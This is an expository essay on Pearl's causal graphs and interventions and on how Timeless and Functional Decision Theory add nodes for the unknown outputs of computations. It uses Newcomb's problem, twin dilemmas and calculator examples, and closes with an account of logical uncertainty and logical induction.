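# Causal graphs and interventions for uncertain computations

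## Causal graphs, interventions and correlated decisions

A causal graph is a diagram in which arrows run from each variable to the variables that directly depend on it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed these graphs into a mathematical theory for inferring one event from another and for predicting what would happen if someone intervened to change something. Researchers in medicine and the social sciences use the theory to estimate the effects of treatments and policies.

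A small group of decision theorists has tried to apply the same graphs to a different kind of unknown, the output of a computation. A computation, in this sense, is an algorithm with all its inputs fixed, so it has exactly one output even if nobody has worked it out yet. Two distant machines that run the same program on the same input will show the same result, so anyone who reads one screen learns what is on the other, although neither machine affects the other. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) proposed adding such outputs to Pearl's graphs, and *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) revised the proposal. Both works came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and focused on cases that have, in place of the two machines, a person or program making a choice and a copy or predictor of that person or program.

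### Structural equations and the Markov condition

Take a pavement beside a lawn with a sprinkler. Pearl (2014), in *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning*, describes it with five variables: the season (X₁), whether it rains (X₂), whether the sprinkler is on (X₃), whether the pavement is wet (X₄) and whether it is slippery (X₅). The season influences the rain and the sprinkler, either of which can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement tends to be slippery. Each variable gets its value from a structural equation,

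Xᵢ = fᵢ(paᵢ, Uᵢ)

where paᵢ stands for the parents of Xᵢ, meaning the variables with an arrow into it, and Uᵢ is a background term for every influence that the model leaves out. For the wet pavement the equation is X₄ = f₄(X₂, X₃, U₄). As examples of what U₄ might cover, Pearl (2019), in *Section in Stuart Russell’s Chapter 13 Probabilistic Reasoning*, offers morning dew and a firefighting helicopter. The graph follows from the equations, since an arrow runs from Xⱼ to Xᵢ exactly when Xⱼ appears in the equation for Xᵢ. No arrow joins the season to slipperiness, because the season affects the footing only by way of the wet pavement. The arrows may not form a loop.

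The functions involve no chance, and all the uncertainty is in the background terms. *How Artificial Intelligence Leads to Knowledge Why* (2025) gives such an equation for a similar sprinkler. The sprinkler runs if the sky is cloudy and one background term is true, or if the sky is clear and a different background term is true. The term for cloudy days stands for everything that might switch the sprinkler on when it is cloudy. The equals sign in a structural equation works like an assignment in a computer program, as Yudkowsky stresses. Although y = x + b and x = y − b are the same equation in algebra, a program that computes y from x differs from one that computes x from y.

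The Markov condition requires the background terms to be independent of one another. It follows that each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. Someone who already knows whether it rained and whether the sprinkler ran, for instance, learns nothing more about the wetness of the pavement from the calendar. The joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of values, then splits into one factor per variable:

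P(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, x₅) = P(x₁) P(x₂ | x₁) P(x₃ | x₁) P(x₄ | x₂, x₃) P(x₅ | x₄)

In Yudkowsky's example, the probability of summer is 25%, of no rain in summer 80%, of the sprinkler running in summer 30%, of the pavement being wet when the sprinkler is running and there is no rain 99%, and of a wet pavement being slippery 80%. Multiplying these gives a probability of just under 5% that all five conditions hold. The formula is a claim about the world that observation could refute, because probability theory doesn't guarantee that the season can be left out of the last two factors.

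Yudkowsky also gives a case where a carelessly drawn graph breaks the condition. Someone rolls a die, writes the result on two slips of paper, and sends one in a sealed envelope to Mongolia and the other to Neptune. At each place, someone rolls a fresh die and adds the number in the envelope. A modeller who draws a separate graph for each place, and treats the envelope as background noise in both, wrongly implies that the two sums are independent. A sum of 10 in Mongolia means that the envelope held at least a 4, so the sum on Neptune must be at least 5. The modeller can fix this by giving the shared number its own node, with an arrow to each sum. The sums are then independent given that number, and the graph contains no causal influence between the planets.

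An unexplained correlation is therefore a sign that the graph lacks a node. Researchers disagree about whether a modeller can always find the missing node. Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, builds the Markov condition into the definition of a causal model but denies that realistic variables satisfying it always exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes Nancy Cartwright's argument that the condition can fail in genuinely indeterministic systems, and attempts by Daniel Hausman and James Woodward to defend it for such systems.

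### Surgery

Suppose that somebody now switches the sprinkler on by hand. The season no longer makes any difference to it. Pearl writes this action as do(X₃ = on) and represents it by deleting the sprinkler's structural equation and putting X₃ = on in its place. Every other equation stays as it was. In the graph, the arrow from season to sprinkler disappears, and the distribution becomes

P(x₁, x₂, x₄, x₅ | do(X₃ = on)) = P(x₁) P(x₂ | x₁) P(x₄ | x₂, X₃ = on) P(x₅ | x₄)

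The intervention removes the factor P(x₃ | x₁) and replaces x₃ with "on" in the remaining factors. This changes the probabilities of a wet and a slippery pavement, which are downstream of X₃, but not those of the season or the rain. The same method works for any variable Xⱼ in a graph that satisfies the Markov condition. The distribution after do(Xⱼ = x′) is the product of all the factors P(xᵢ | paᵢ) except the one for Xⱼ, with probability zero for every combination in which Xⱼ has a value other than x′.

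This operation, which Pearl and others call surgery, assumes that each equation describes a separate mechanism that keeps working when we replace another. Under the Markov condition, the effect of an intervention depends only on the graph and the ordinary conditional probabilities, so we can calculate it without knowing the exact functions or the distribution of the background terms.

A simpler version of the example, with invented numbers, shows how much surgery differs from observation. The season is dry or rainy with equal probability. In the dry season, the probability of rain is 10% and the probability that the sprinkler is on is 80%. In the rainy season, these probabilities are 60% and 20%. The pavement is wet exactly when it rains or the sprinkler is on.

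| Situation | Probability of rain |
|---|---|
| Nothing further known | 35% |
| Somebody sees the sprinkler running | 20% |
| Somebody switches the sprinkler on | 35% |
| Somebody sees a wet pavement | 47% |
| Somebody wets the pavement with a hose | 35% |

A running sprinkler is evidence of the dry season, and so evidence against rain, but only if the observer did not switch it on. Similarly, a wet pavement is evidence of rain unless the observer has just hosed it down. Duke University's *Lecture 15* borrows an example from Pearl of the mistake people make when they mix an "if" about evidence with an "if" about causes: if the grass is wet, it rained; if we break this bottle, the grass gets wet; so if we break this bottle, it rained.

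### Why a distribution is not enough

The result of surgery depends on which way the arrows point, and probabilities alone often don't determine that. Pearl illustrates this with a graph that has one arrow, from fire to smoke. If the probability of fire is 10%, and that of smoke is 90% with a fire and 10% without, then smoke has an overall probability of 18%. A graph with the arrow reversed can start with an 18% probability of smoke and give fire a probability of 50% with smoke and about 1.2% without. The two graphs assign the same probability to each of the four combinations of fire and smoke, so observation alone cannot favour either graph.

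The graphs Fire → Smoke and Smoke → Fire give different probabilities of fire when someone clears the smoke with a fan. Surgery on the first graph leaves the probability at 10%, while surgery on the second lowers it to 1.2%, which wrongly implies that airing the room can put out a fire.

Graphs that fit exactly the same distributions are observationally equivalent. Thomas Verma and Pearl proved in 1990 that two graphs are equivalent if and only if they join the same pairs of variables and have the same collisions. A collision is a place where two arrows point into one variable and no arrow joins the variables they come from. The chains X → Y → Z and X ← Y ← Z are therefore equivalent to each other and to the fork X ← Y → Z, although intervening on Y has different effects in each. The collision X → Y ← Z can be distinguished from these three graphs because its X and Z are independent until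 one learns Y.

According to *Reconciling Causality and Statistics* (2020), the causal model thus specifies the effect of an intervention, but the distribution it generates does not. Pearl made the same complaint about the language of probability in a passage of his book *Causality*, quoted by Poole and Mackworth (2023) in *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 11.1*. Probability theory can express that mud and rain are correlated, but not that mud does not cause rain.

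We can determine the arrows between physical events in several ways. One is to run the experiment with the fan. Another is to use the times at which the events happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states a theorem of Pearl's that if causes always precede their effects and the model omits no common cause, then under some further technical conditions the distribution determines the whole graph. A third way is to use knowledge of the mechanism and ask, in Pearl's phrase, "who is responding to whom".

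### Two rules for choosing

The two best-known theories of rational choice both use expected utility. An agent gives each possible outcome x a number u(x) for how much she values it, weights that number by the probability of x if she performs the act a, and adds up the results. She then picks the act with the highest total. The theories differ over whether to read "if she performs the act" in the sense of seeing or of doing.

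- Evidential decision theory (EDT): EU(a) = Σₓ u(x) P(x | a)
- Causal decision theory (CDT): EU(a) = Σₓ u(x) P(x | do(a))

A follower of EDT treats her act as evidence and asks how good an outcome to expect given that evidence. A follower of CDT intervenes on the act and counts only its effects. CDT can also be stated without Pearl's notation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes versions by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, Brian Skyrms and David Lewis, which use probabilities of subjunctive conditionals or divide the world into what the act can and cannot influence. These versions recommend the same acts wherever their background assumptions hold. Yudkowsky and Soares chose Pearl's graphs because they are among the easiest to formalise.

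The formulas usually agree, since most acts that correlate with a good outcome do so because they cause it. They disagree when something else produces the correlation. A standard case is Skyrms's smoking lesion problem, set in an imaginary world where smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer, which only 1% of other people get. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping the cancer $1,000,000. A CDT agent smokes, because surgery on the act cuts the arrow from the lesion and leaves the risk of cancer unchanged. An EDT agent, on the usual account, refrains, since smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. That looks like a mistake, and some defenders of EDT deny that she would make it. They argue that her urge to smoke already gives her this evidence before she acts.

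### Newcomb's problem and the twins

The smoking lesion counts against EDT, and to many people Newcomb's problem seems to count against CDT. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent may take both of two boxes or only box B. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box. The predictor has now gone, and the contents of the boxes will not change.

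| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A CDT agent takes both boxes. In her graph, some earlier state of her mind influences both the prediction and the act. Surgery on the act removes the arrow from that state, so the chance that box B is full is the same whatever she does, and in each column the bottom row pays $1,000 more. An EDT agent takes only box B, because learning that she had done so would make it very likely that the box is full. (The formula gives her no answer for an act to which she already assigns probability zero, since conditioning on such an act is undefined.)

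Neither camp has persuaded the other. One-boxers point out that they end up with the million. The usual reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the problem is an odd case in which someone has arranged to reward irrationality. A causal theorist can add that before the predictor arrives it is sensible to cultivate a disposition to take one box, but that taking one box is still irrational once the predictor has left. The smoking lesion makes it harder to side wholly with EDT, because there the same habit of choosing the act that brings good news costs the agent $1,000 and gains her nothing.

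The puzzle also arises without the predictor, who can seem like science fiction. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent and her psychological twin must each cooperate or defect without communicating. Both know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000. If both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the cooperator receives nothing.

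For each player, these are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice replacing the prediction. Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems are essentially the same. A CDT agent defects, because nothing she does affects her twin and defecting pays $1,000 more whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so both get $1,000. An EDT agent cooperates, because her cooperation would be good evidence that her twin cooperates too.

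To compare her options, the CDT agent imagines cooperating and then defecting, holding the probabilities of her twin's choices fixed. If the twins are perfectly alike, at least one of these scenarios gives weight to a case in which they choose differently, even though she knows this won't happen. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the twins to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Someone wondering what one calculator will display would not imagine the other showing a different answer. They hold that the twins' choices are linked in the same way, through the function that both compute, and a graph of physical causes has no variable for that function.

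### Not having done the sum

A graph can include that function's output as a variable only if one can be unsure of the output, which standard probability theory does not allow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the theory's basic rules that every tautology has probability 1 and every contradiction probability 0. Anyone who is certain of some premises must also be certain of whatever follows from them, so certainty about the axioms of arithmetic requires certainty about every theorem. Yet a person who has not done the sum may be unsure whether 6288 + 1048 is 7336 or 7326, and she can be more or less reasonable in how she bets on it. Uncertainty about facts that follow from what one knows, but that one has not worked out, is called logical uncertainty. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed ways of assigning probabilities to such facts since at least Daniel Garber's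 work in 1983. Yudkowsky and Soares simply assume that an agent has a variable for the value of 6288 + 1048, with most of its probability on 7336.

Such a variable would be unusual in a graph with a season and a sprinkler, because nobody can make 6288 + 1048 equal 7337 the way one can switch on a sprinkler in any weather. Beckers, who works on ordinary causal models and not on this extension, follows Pearl in requiring that an intervention can in principle set any of a model's internal variables to any value, whatever the values of the rest. He notes that this requirement excludes logical relations between the variables. A graph with separate nodes for 6288 + 1048 and 1048 + 6288 would violate it, since it makes no sense to set the two nodes to different numbers. Still, the calculators agree with each other, as do the twins, and the Mongolian and Neptunian sums became tractable only when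 the number they shared had its own node. Can a causal graph include the output of a computation in the same way, and can an agent perform surgery on it?

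## Adding a node for the unknown output of a computation

The proposal to give a computation's output its own node dates from August 2009, when several contributors to the website Less Wrong were working on decision theory. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) described an agent that views the universe as a program that calls the agent's algorithm as a subroutine. The agent uses a "mathematical intuition subroutine", which Dai left unspecified, to work out what would follow from each output the algorithm might return. Dai then asked Yudkowsky why he had not mentioned earlier that his own theory, still unpublished, was mainly about logical uncertainty.

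Yudkowsky replied with a summary, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009). In its "first lemma", he wrote that a probability distribution that factors as Pearl's do and also covers the unknown outputs of known computations "appears to need cause-like nodes" for those outputs. He supported this briefly with an example of calculators on Mars and Venus that both multiply 123 by 456. The 2010 paper first shows how an ordinary physical correlation behaves, then makes the argument at length with another pair of calculators.

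### Opening the envelopes

In the physical case, the dice sums in Mongolia and on Neptune both include the same number, which was sent to each place in a sealed envelope. Before anyone looks, the chance that the sum on Neptune is 10 is 1/12. Learning that the sum in Mongolia is 10 doubles this chance to 1/6, because the number in the envelopes must then be 4, 5 or 6.

Suppose instead that somebody opens the envelope on Neptune and finds a 4. The sum there will be 10 only if the fresh die shows a 6, which has a chance of 1/6 regardless of any news from Mongolia. The correlation came from a physical fact that nobody had inspected, so it disappeared when somebody opened the envelope.

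The Markov condition guarantees that two events are uncorrelated once someone has observed all of their causes and none of their common effects. Yudkowsky then describes a case in which a person has made every relevant physical observation and the events remain correlated.

### Two calculators

A factory makes two pocket calculators and ships one to Mongolia and the other to Neptune. Both have the same sum to do, 678 × 987. A woman who has not done the multiplication knows only that the answer is either 669186 or 669168, and she gives each a probability of 50%. (Multiplying the last digits, 8 × 7 = 56, would settle the matter in favour of 669186, but she hasn't thought of that.)

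She may inspect the calculators as closely as she likes, down to the position of every atom. A graph of the physical causes has five variables: the factory F, the states of the two calculators, C_M and C_N, and their displays, O_M and O_N. The arrows run F → C_M → O_M and F → C_N → O_N. Since she has observed C_M and C_N, the graph implies that the displays are independent:

P(O_M = 669186, O_N = 669186 | C_M, C_N) = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

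The right figure is 0.5, because she thinks the product is as likely as not to be 669186, and if it is, both machines will show it.

| Mongolia shows | Neptune shows | Physical graph | Right probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 669186 | 669186 | 25% | 50% |
| 669186 | 669168 | 25% | 0% |
| 669168 | 669186 | 25% | 0% |
| 669168 | 669168 | 25% | 50% |

Yudkowsky uses bets to show what the mistake costs. In an example with invented stakes, one ticket pays $100 if the two displays differ. Someone who trusts the physical graph would pay up to $50 for it, though it will never pay out. She would also sell two tickets for $25 each, one that pays $100 if both displays show 669186 and one that pays $100 if both show 669168. She collects $50 for the pair and has to pay out $100 whatever the product turns out to be. The person betting against her only needs to know that both machines work and are doing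 the same calculation, and doesn't have to do it himself.

### The search for a physical explanation

A physical link missing from the graph could explain why the machines' results agree, so Altair (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, describes a case where such a link is as implausible as possible. Mayan engineers build a multiplying device out of cords and pegs, while cartographers in Song Dynasty China automate the abacus. Their civilisations have had no contact for thousands of years. Both groups use their machines to multiply 758439 by 990452. Anyone who learns that the third digit of the Chinese result is odd should be practically certain that the third digit of the Mayan result is odd too, but a graph that leaves the two results unconnected keeps the probability at one half.

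Altair then shows that adding a link would not help. Let c stand for any physical source of correlation whatever, s₁ and s₂ for the states of the machines, and o₁ and o₂ for their outputs. If c affects the outputs only through the states, then

P(o₁, o₂ | s₁, s₂) = Σ_c P(o₁ | s₁) P(o₂ | s₂) P(c | s₁, s₂) = P(o₁ | s₁) P(o₂ | s₂)

The first two factors do not contain c, and the probabilities of the values of c add up to 1. So once someone knows the states, the common source no longer affects the probabilities of the outputs, and the outputs are independent again. A shared factory, or a shared history of mathematics, can explain why both machines multiply, but not why an observer who already knows that they multiply should expect them to agree on this product.

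A standard causal model puts all its uncertainty in the background terms. The woman with the calculators knows every background term that matters, but she doesn't know what value the function takes. If she could see all the consequences of her knowledge at once, she would give 669186 a probability of 1 on each display. Multiplying those probabilities would give the correct joint probability of 1, so the physical graph would work for her. The added node is for people who have not done the calculation, since the physical graph fails only for them.

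### The repaired graph

Several repairs would produce the right-hand column of the table. One is to merge the two displays into a single node. Altair rejects this because the displays are separate objects, and one machine might have a faulty carry mechanism and show a different number.

Another option is to draw an arrow from O_M to O_N. This gives the right probabilities when people only observe, but the wrong ones when someone intervenes. If someone in Mongolia pastes a paper strip reading 669168 over the display, the graph wrongly predicts the same number on Neptune.

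The modeller could also leave the displays unconnected and allow their background terms to be correlated. But then the Markov condition fails, so the formula for the effects of interventions no longer holds. The standard remedy in causal modelling, which also worked for the dice, is to add a node for whatever the background terms share. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, adds such a node to the smoking lesion problem, in case something besides the lesion affects both smoking and cancer.

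Yudkowsky applies this remedy to the calculators, though what they have in common is the answer to a sum. The new node, O_P, stands for the output of the computation 678 × 987. The repaired graph has an equation for each of its six variables:

- F = f_F(U_F)
- C_M = f_CM(F, U_CM)
- C_N = f_CN(F, U_CN)
- O_P = f_P(U_P), which is 669186 or 669168 with probability 0.5 each
- O_M = f_OM(C_M, O_P, U_OM)
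- O_N = f_ON(C_N, O_P, U_ON)

For a calculator in working order, the last two functions return the value of O_P. The joint distribution is

P(F) P(C_M | F) P(C_N | F) P(O_P) P(O_M | C_M, O_P) P(O_N | C_N, O_P)

Suppose she has checked that both machines work. To find the probability that both show 669186, she sums over the two possible values of O_P. If O_P is 669186, which has probability 0.5, each display shows that number with probability 1. If O_P is 669168, neither does. The total is 0.5 × 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 × 0 = 0.5, as it should be. The same sum for displays that show different numbers gives 0.5 × 1 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 × 1 = 0.

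The Markov condition now also holds. Given C_M and O_P, the display in Mongolia is independent of the factory, the other calculator and the other display, because someone who knows the product and that the machine works can learn nothing more about its display from them. O_P has no parents, so the condition requires it to be independent of F, C_M and C_N. It is independent of them for this observer, who can't trace through what a calculator's wiring will do and so gets no evidence about 678 × 987 from the wiring.

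When both machines are known to work, the fork O_M ← O_P → O_N remains. Observation alone is not enough to distinguish a fork from a chain, so the graph O_M → O_P → O_N would fit her probabilities equally well. But in the chain, the paper strip in Mongolia would change the product of 678 and 987, and with it the display on Neptune. Tampering with the displays can therefore rule out arrows that lead from them. No similar experiment can confirm the arrows out of O_P, because nobody can set the product to 669168 and see what the calculators do.

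Someone who only wants to predict the displays doesn't need the node and can just write down the right-hand column of the table. Dai's agent works in roughly this way, assigning probabilities directly to whole runs of programs without a graph. Yudkowsky's lemma therefore applies only to someone who wants the distribution in Pearl's factorised form, and the main reason to want that form is to calculate interventions. In TDT and FDT, the agent intervenes on a node of this kind, which represents, in Yudkowsky and Soares's words, "a logical fact (about how her decision function behaves)".

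### A hidden variable

Pearl calls a variable latent if the modeller cannot observe it directly and has to infer its value from other variables. O_P is latent because we can only learn a product through some physical process. We can read a display, or calculate the product with a pencil or in our heads, and each of these can go wrong. The result of the pencil calculation is another child of O_P, alongside the two displays.

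*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* gives an example in which three calculators with small random faults multiply 123 by 456. Two of them show 56,088 and one shows 56,086. Most people would conclude that the answer is probably 56,088 and that the third machine made an error. To use invented numbers, suppose that the two answers were equally likely beforehand, and that each machine independently shows the right one 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. The three displays then have a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 if the product is 56,088, and of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 if it is 56,086. The first is nine times the second, so the probability of 56,088 is 90%. A fourth calculator of the same make will show 56,088 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%.

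Readings from three displays change the probabilities for the hidden node, which in turn change the prediction for a fourth display. The calculation would be the same if, in place of the calculators, three careless clerks had copied a number from a sealed envelope. This is the best support for Yudkowsky's term "cause-like", because under observation the unknown product behaves just as an unknown physical common cause would. The example doesn't support treating the product as a cause under surgery on the graph.

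O_P differs from every other variable in the graph in what its background term, U_P, represents. The other background terms represent influences that the model leaves out. The two factors completely determine the product of 678 and 987, so U_P represents only the fact that the modeller has not calculated it.

### Algorithms, computations and gates

Yudkowsky distinguishes a computation from an algorithm. The multiplication procedure built into both calculators is an algorithm. It accepts any two numbers and has no output until it receives them, so it could not give a node a value. By contrast, 678 × 987 is a computation and has one output.

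Machines belong under the same node when they perform the same computation. Two identical calculators, one working on 678 × 987 and the other on 345 × 612, run the same algorithm, but they need separate computation nodes because an observer can't learn anything about one display from the other. Altair puts the Mayan cords and the Chinese abacus under a single node because they compute the same product, even though they share no parts or design. A calculator that does the multiplication next year belongs under the same node as one that does it today, because the product doesn't depend on when it is calculated.

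An observer may also be unsure which computation a machine is running. Yudkowsky represents this doubt with a gating variable, which determines which of several computation nodes gets through to the machine's output. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the calculator on Neptune has 678 × 987 to do and a 20% chance that someone has keyed in 345 × 612. The graph needs a second computation node, O_Q, for the product of 345 and 612, and a gate G. Arrows run from O_P, O_Q and G to the display, and for a working machine the equation is

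O_N = O_P if G = "678 × 987", and O_N = O_Q if G = "345 × 612"

The chance that both displays show 669186 falls from 50% to 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. If the display in Mongolia shows 669186, the display on Neptune has an 80% chance of showing it too. If the display on Neptune shows a number near 211,000, the observer learns which keys somebody pressed but nothing about 678 × 987.

The gate is an ordinary physical variable that describes the keys and circuits of one machine. Anyone who opens the machine can read off the gate's value, but not the value of O_P or O_Q. The graph thus separates uncertainty about what a machine is doing from uncertainty about what the answer is, even though both make the display hard to predict.

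The same method also applies to people and programs that make choices. For a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of unknown type, Altair draws a node for each decision algorithm the opponent might be using and connects them all to the opponent's choice. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) sketch a graph for an opponent who copies the agent 80% of the time and otherwise does the opposite. A random variable X in the graph determines which of the two happens.

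### What the arrows from the node mean

In the repaired graph, the arrow from a product to a pocket calculator organises the beliefs of someone who has not worked out the product. It can be misread as a claim that numbers physically act on matter, which Yudkowsky denies. The keys, circuits and battery completely explain why the display lights up as it does.

Altair defines a logical node as representing "the network builder's subjective uncertainty" about a logical fact, so different people will draw different graphs of the same two calculators. For someone who has multiplied 8 by 7 and seen that the answer must end in 6, O_P is a constant, and the purely physical graph is adequate. In the dice example, nobody can work out the number just by thinking. They have to learn it from the envelope or from something the envelope has affected.

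Readers have nevertheless objected to the vocabulary. Anna Salamon's *Decision theory* (2009), posted the month after Yudkowsky's summary, included a "Platonic mathematical computation" as a node in a graph of Newcomb's problem. One reader commented that the phrase had begun to sound like "phlogiston", the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. Another saw no need to relate what happens in two heads to abstract mathematics, and preferred to compare the two physical processes directly. This reader argued that we can call two plants similar without taking them for copies of a Platonic plant.

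This is a reasonable objection to the metaphysics, and the theory loses nothing by dropping the word "Platonic". It is a weaker objection to the node. An observer who compares physical processes directly, without a common parent, needs 45 pairwise links to record that ten calculators will agree. With a common parent she needs ten arrows, and she can also represent the machines as erring independently around a right answer. A modeller can use the node for convenience without taking a view on whether numbers exist. But comparing the processes directly raises the harder problem of how to establish that two of them are doing the same sum.

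### Where to put the nodes

In the calculator example, we are told which machines share a computation. According to Altair, a fully developed version of TDT would have to identify this itself. Given a large causal graph, it would find the nodes that are results of calculations, group those that come from the same calculation, and give each group a new parent. One of these parents would be the output of the agent's own decision computation.

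No one has turned this description into a procedure that a machine could follow. Altair says that deciding when and where to add logical nodes, and which conditional probabilities to attach to them, is "not yet an algorithmic process". He compares it to the symbol grounding problem, the question of how the symbols that a program manipulates get their meaning. Soares and Fallenstein similarly worry that a sufficiently accurate model of the world would consist of molecules, with nothing labelled "algorithm". They add that it is unclear how to encode logical relations in a graph, or how a change to one node should spread to the rest. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), which restates FDT using causal graphs, likewise concludes that its interventions would need "something like a formal theory of logical causality".

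It isn't clear which uncertainty counts as logical. Altair observes that if the universe is deterministic, every probability could be uncertainty about what the laws of physics imply. The die that someone rolled before sealing the envelopes landed as it did because of earlier conditions, so its result is also an output that nobody has worked out. Altair leaves open where a modeller should stop treating causes as matters of chance and start treating them as unfinished calculations. In practice, people draw the line by what they could conceivably compute, so they count uncertainty about the product as logical but not uncertainty about the die. That line will move as their abilities change.

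Yudkowsky himself calls Bayesian networks, the family of probability graphs that includes Pearl's, "poorly suited" to uncertainty about mathematical proofs. The calculator example shows part of the reason. A network has a fixed list of variables and a fixed table of probabilities for each. When the woman notices that 8 × 7 ends in 6, her probability for 669186 rises from 50% to 100%, although she has observed nothing new about the factory, the calculators or the displays. The graph can describe her uncertainty before and after that thought, but it has no variable for the thought itself. Somebody searching for a proof has such thoughts all the time, and many of them connect statements that had seemed unrelated.

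A single product known to be one of two numbers avoids most of this. In the 2009 post, Yudkowsky listed harder cases that he had no general way to graph, including computations that depend on other computations and computations that reason about others without simulating them, as a predictor who thinks about an agent in general terms would. Even in the easy case, the repaired equations need a probability for O_P that comes from outside the graph. The calculator story simply supplies 50%, as Altair's story does for the third digit. Altair expects such figures to come from "some other reasoning process" and lists how to form them among the theory's open problems.

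## Probabilities for the outputs of computations

The 50% in the calculator example has to come from a theory of logical uncertainty. Standard probability theory rules out such probabilities for the outputs of computations, but the best-known argument for standard probability theory seems to apply equally well to an unfinished sum and a die roll.

### Betting on a sum

In work published in the 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the laws of probability with an argument about bets. Suppose somebody has rolled a die under a cup, and a woman must set a price for each of six tickets, one per number. The ticket for the number rolled will pay $1, and she has to buy or sell at her own prices. If they add up to $1.20, a bookmaker can sell her all six tickets, collect $1.20 and pay back $1 whatever the die shows. If they add up to 90 cents, he can buy all six from her and gain 10 cents.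 A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a "Dutch book", and she avoids one only if her prices add up to $1.

The argument about the die also applies to the seventh digit of 758439 × 990452, the product that Altair's Mayan and Chinese machines calculate. If someone sets prices for ten tickets, one for each possible digit, and the prices don't add up to $1, she will lose money to a bookmaker, even one who doesn't know the product. If she has no reason to favour any digit, she should charge 10 cents for each ticket, as she would for a ten-sided die.

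The argument proves too much, because it would require a reasoner to be certain of every theorem. A bookmaker who has done the multiplication knows that the digit is a 4, so he buys that ticket from her for 10 cents, and arithmetic alone guarantees him a gain of 90 cents. Only a price of $1 would have protected her. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) attributes the general point to the philosopher Ellery Eells, who observed in 1990 that anyone who knows a logical fact that a reasoner doesn't know can make a Dutch book against her.

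A bookmaker who peeked under the cup could beat her prices on the die, but nobody thinks worse of her prices for that. The natural repair is to excuse losses she could have foreseen only by doing more mathematics than she has time for. Ian Hacking suggested a weakening of this kind in 1967, but it is hard to say exactly which losses to excuse.

### Gaifman's limited agents

The philosopher and logician Haim Gaifman proposed one answer in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004). He applied the laws of probability only to a limited set of sentences and the deductions an agent can make within it. For example, she can deduce in one step that the seventh digit cannot be both a 4 and a 5, so her probabilities for those two claims must not add up to more than 1. Proving that the digit is a 4 takes a long series of intermediate sums, and if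 those are outside her set, she may leave the probability of that claim at 10%. As she thinks further, the set grows, and she may have to revise her probabilities.

This explains how a reasonable person can be unsure of a theorem. But the restriction doesn't require her to give each digit a probability of 10%. She could give the digit 4 a probability of 60% and split the other 40% among the other nine digits without breaking any rule she can check. Garrabrant and colleagues criticize methods that only suspend a law of probability until somebody proves the relevant implication, because these methods don't determine what to believe in the meantime.

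### Logical induction

Their own method, logical induction, limits the bookmaker's computing time and evaluates the reasoner on all her bets instead of just one. Every day, the reasoner sets prices for sentences in a formal language, such as "this program outputs 0 on input 7". A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 75 cents expresses a probability of 75%. A slow deductive process, such as a program that lists all proofs in order of length, publishes more theorems each day.

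Traders buy and sell at her prices. For each day n, a trader produces a strategy that turns the prices so far into a list of orders. It must produce this strategy in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The orders must also vary continuously with the prices. Otherwise some sentences would have no stable price, such as one that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Traders would all buy it below 50 cents and all sell it at 50 cents or above. If a trader's orders vary continuously, there must be a price between those at which it buys and those at which it sells where it does neither.

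We value a trader's holdings under every way of marking sentences true or false that fits the theorems published so far and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed amount but rise without limit. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader that buys one share a day gains 50 cents on each once the theorem is published, so its profits have no limit. Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever settle. If "A or B" is a theorem but neither A nor B is provable, ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost $5 together and are worth at least $10.

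A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable one exists for any deductive process. Their algorithm lists the possible traders, adds more of them each day to one combined trader, and looks for prices at which the combined trader makes no trades. The bookmaker who has multiplied 758439 by 990452 does not exploit a logical inductor, because he gains 90 cents only once, and exploitation requires profits that grow without limit while the risk stays bounded.

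The criterion guarantees that each price converges to a limit, because a trader could otherwise repeatedly buy when the price was low and sell when it was high. These limiting prices obey the laws of probability, with every theorem at $1 and every contradiction at $0. A reasoner could also get the right limit for theorems by pricing everything at $0 and raising each theorem to $1 when its proof appears, but logical induction can reach good prices long before then.

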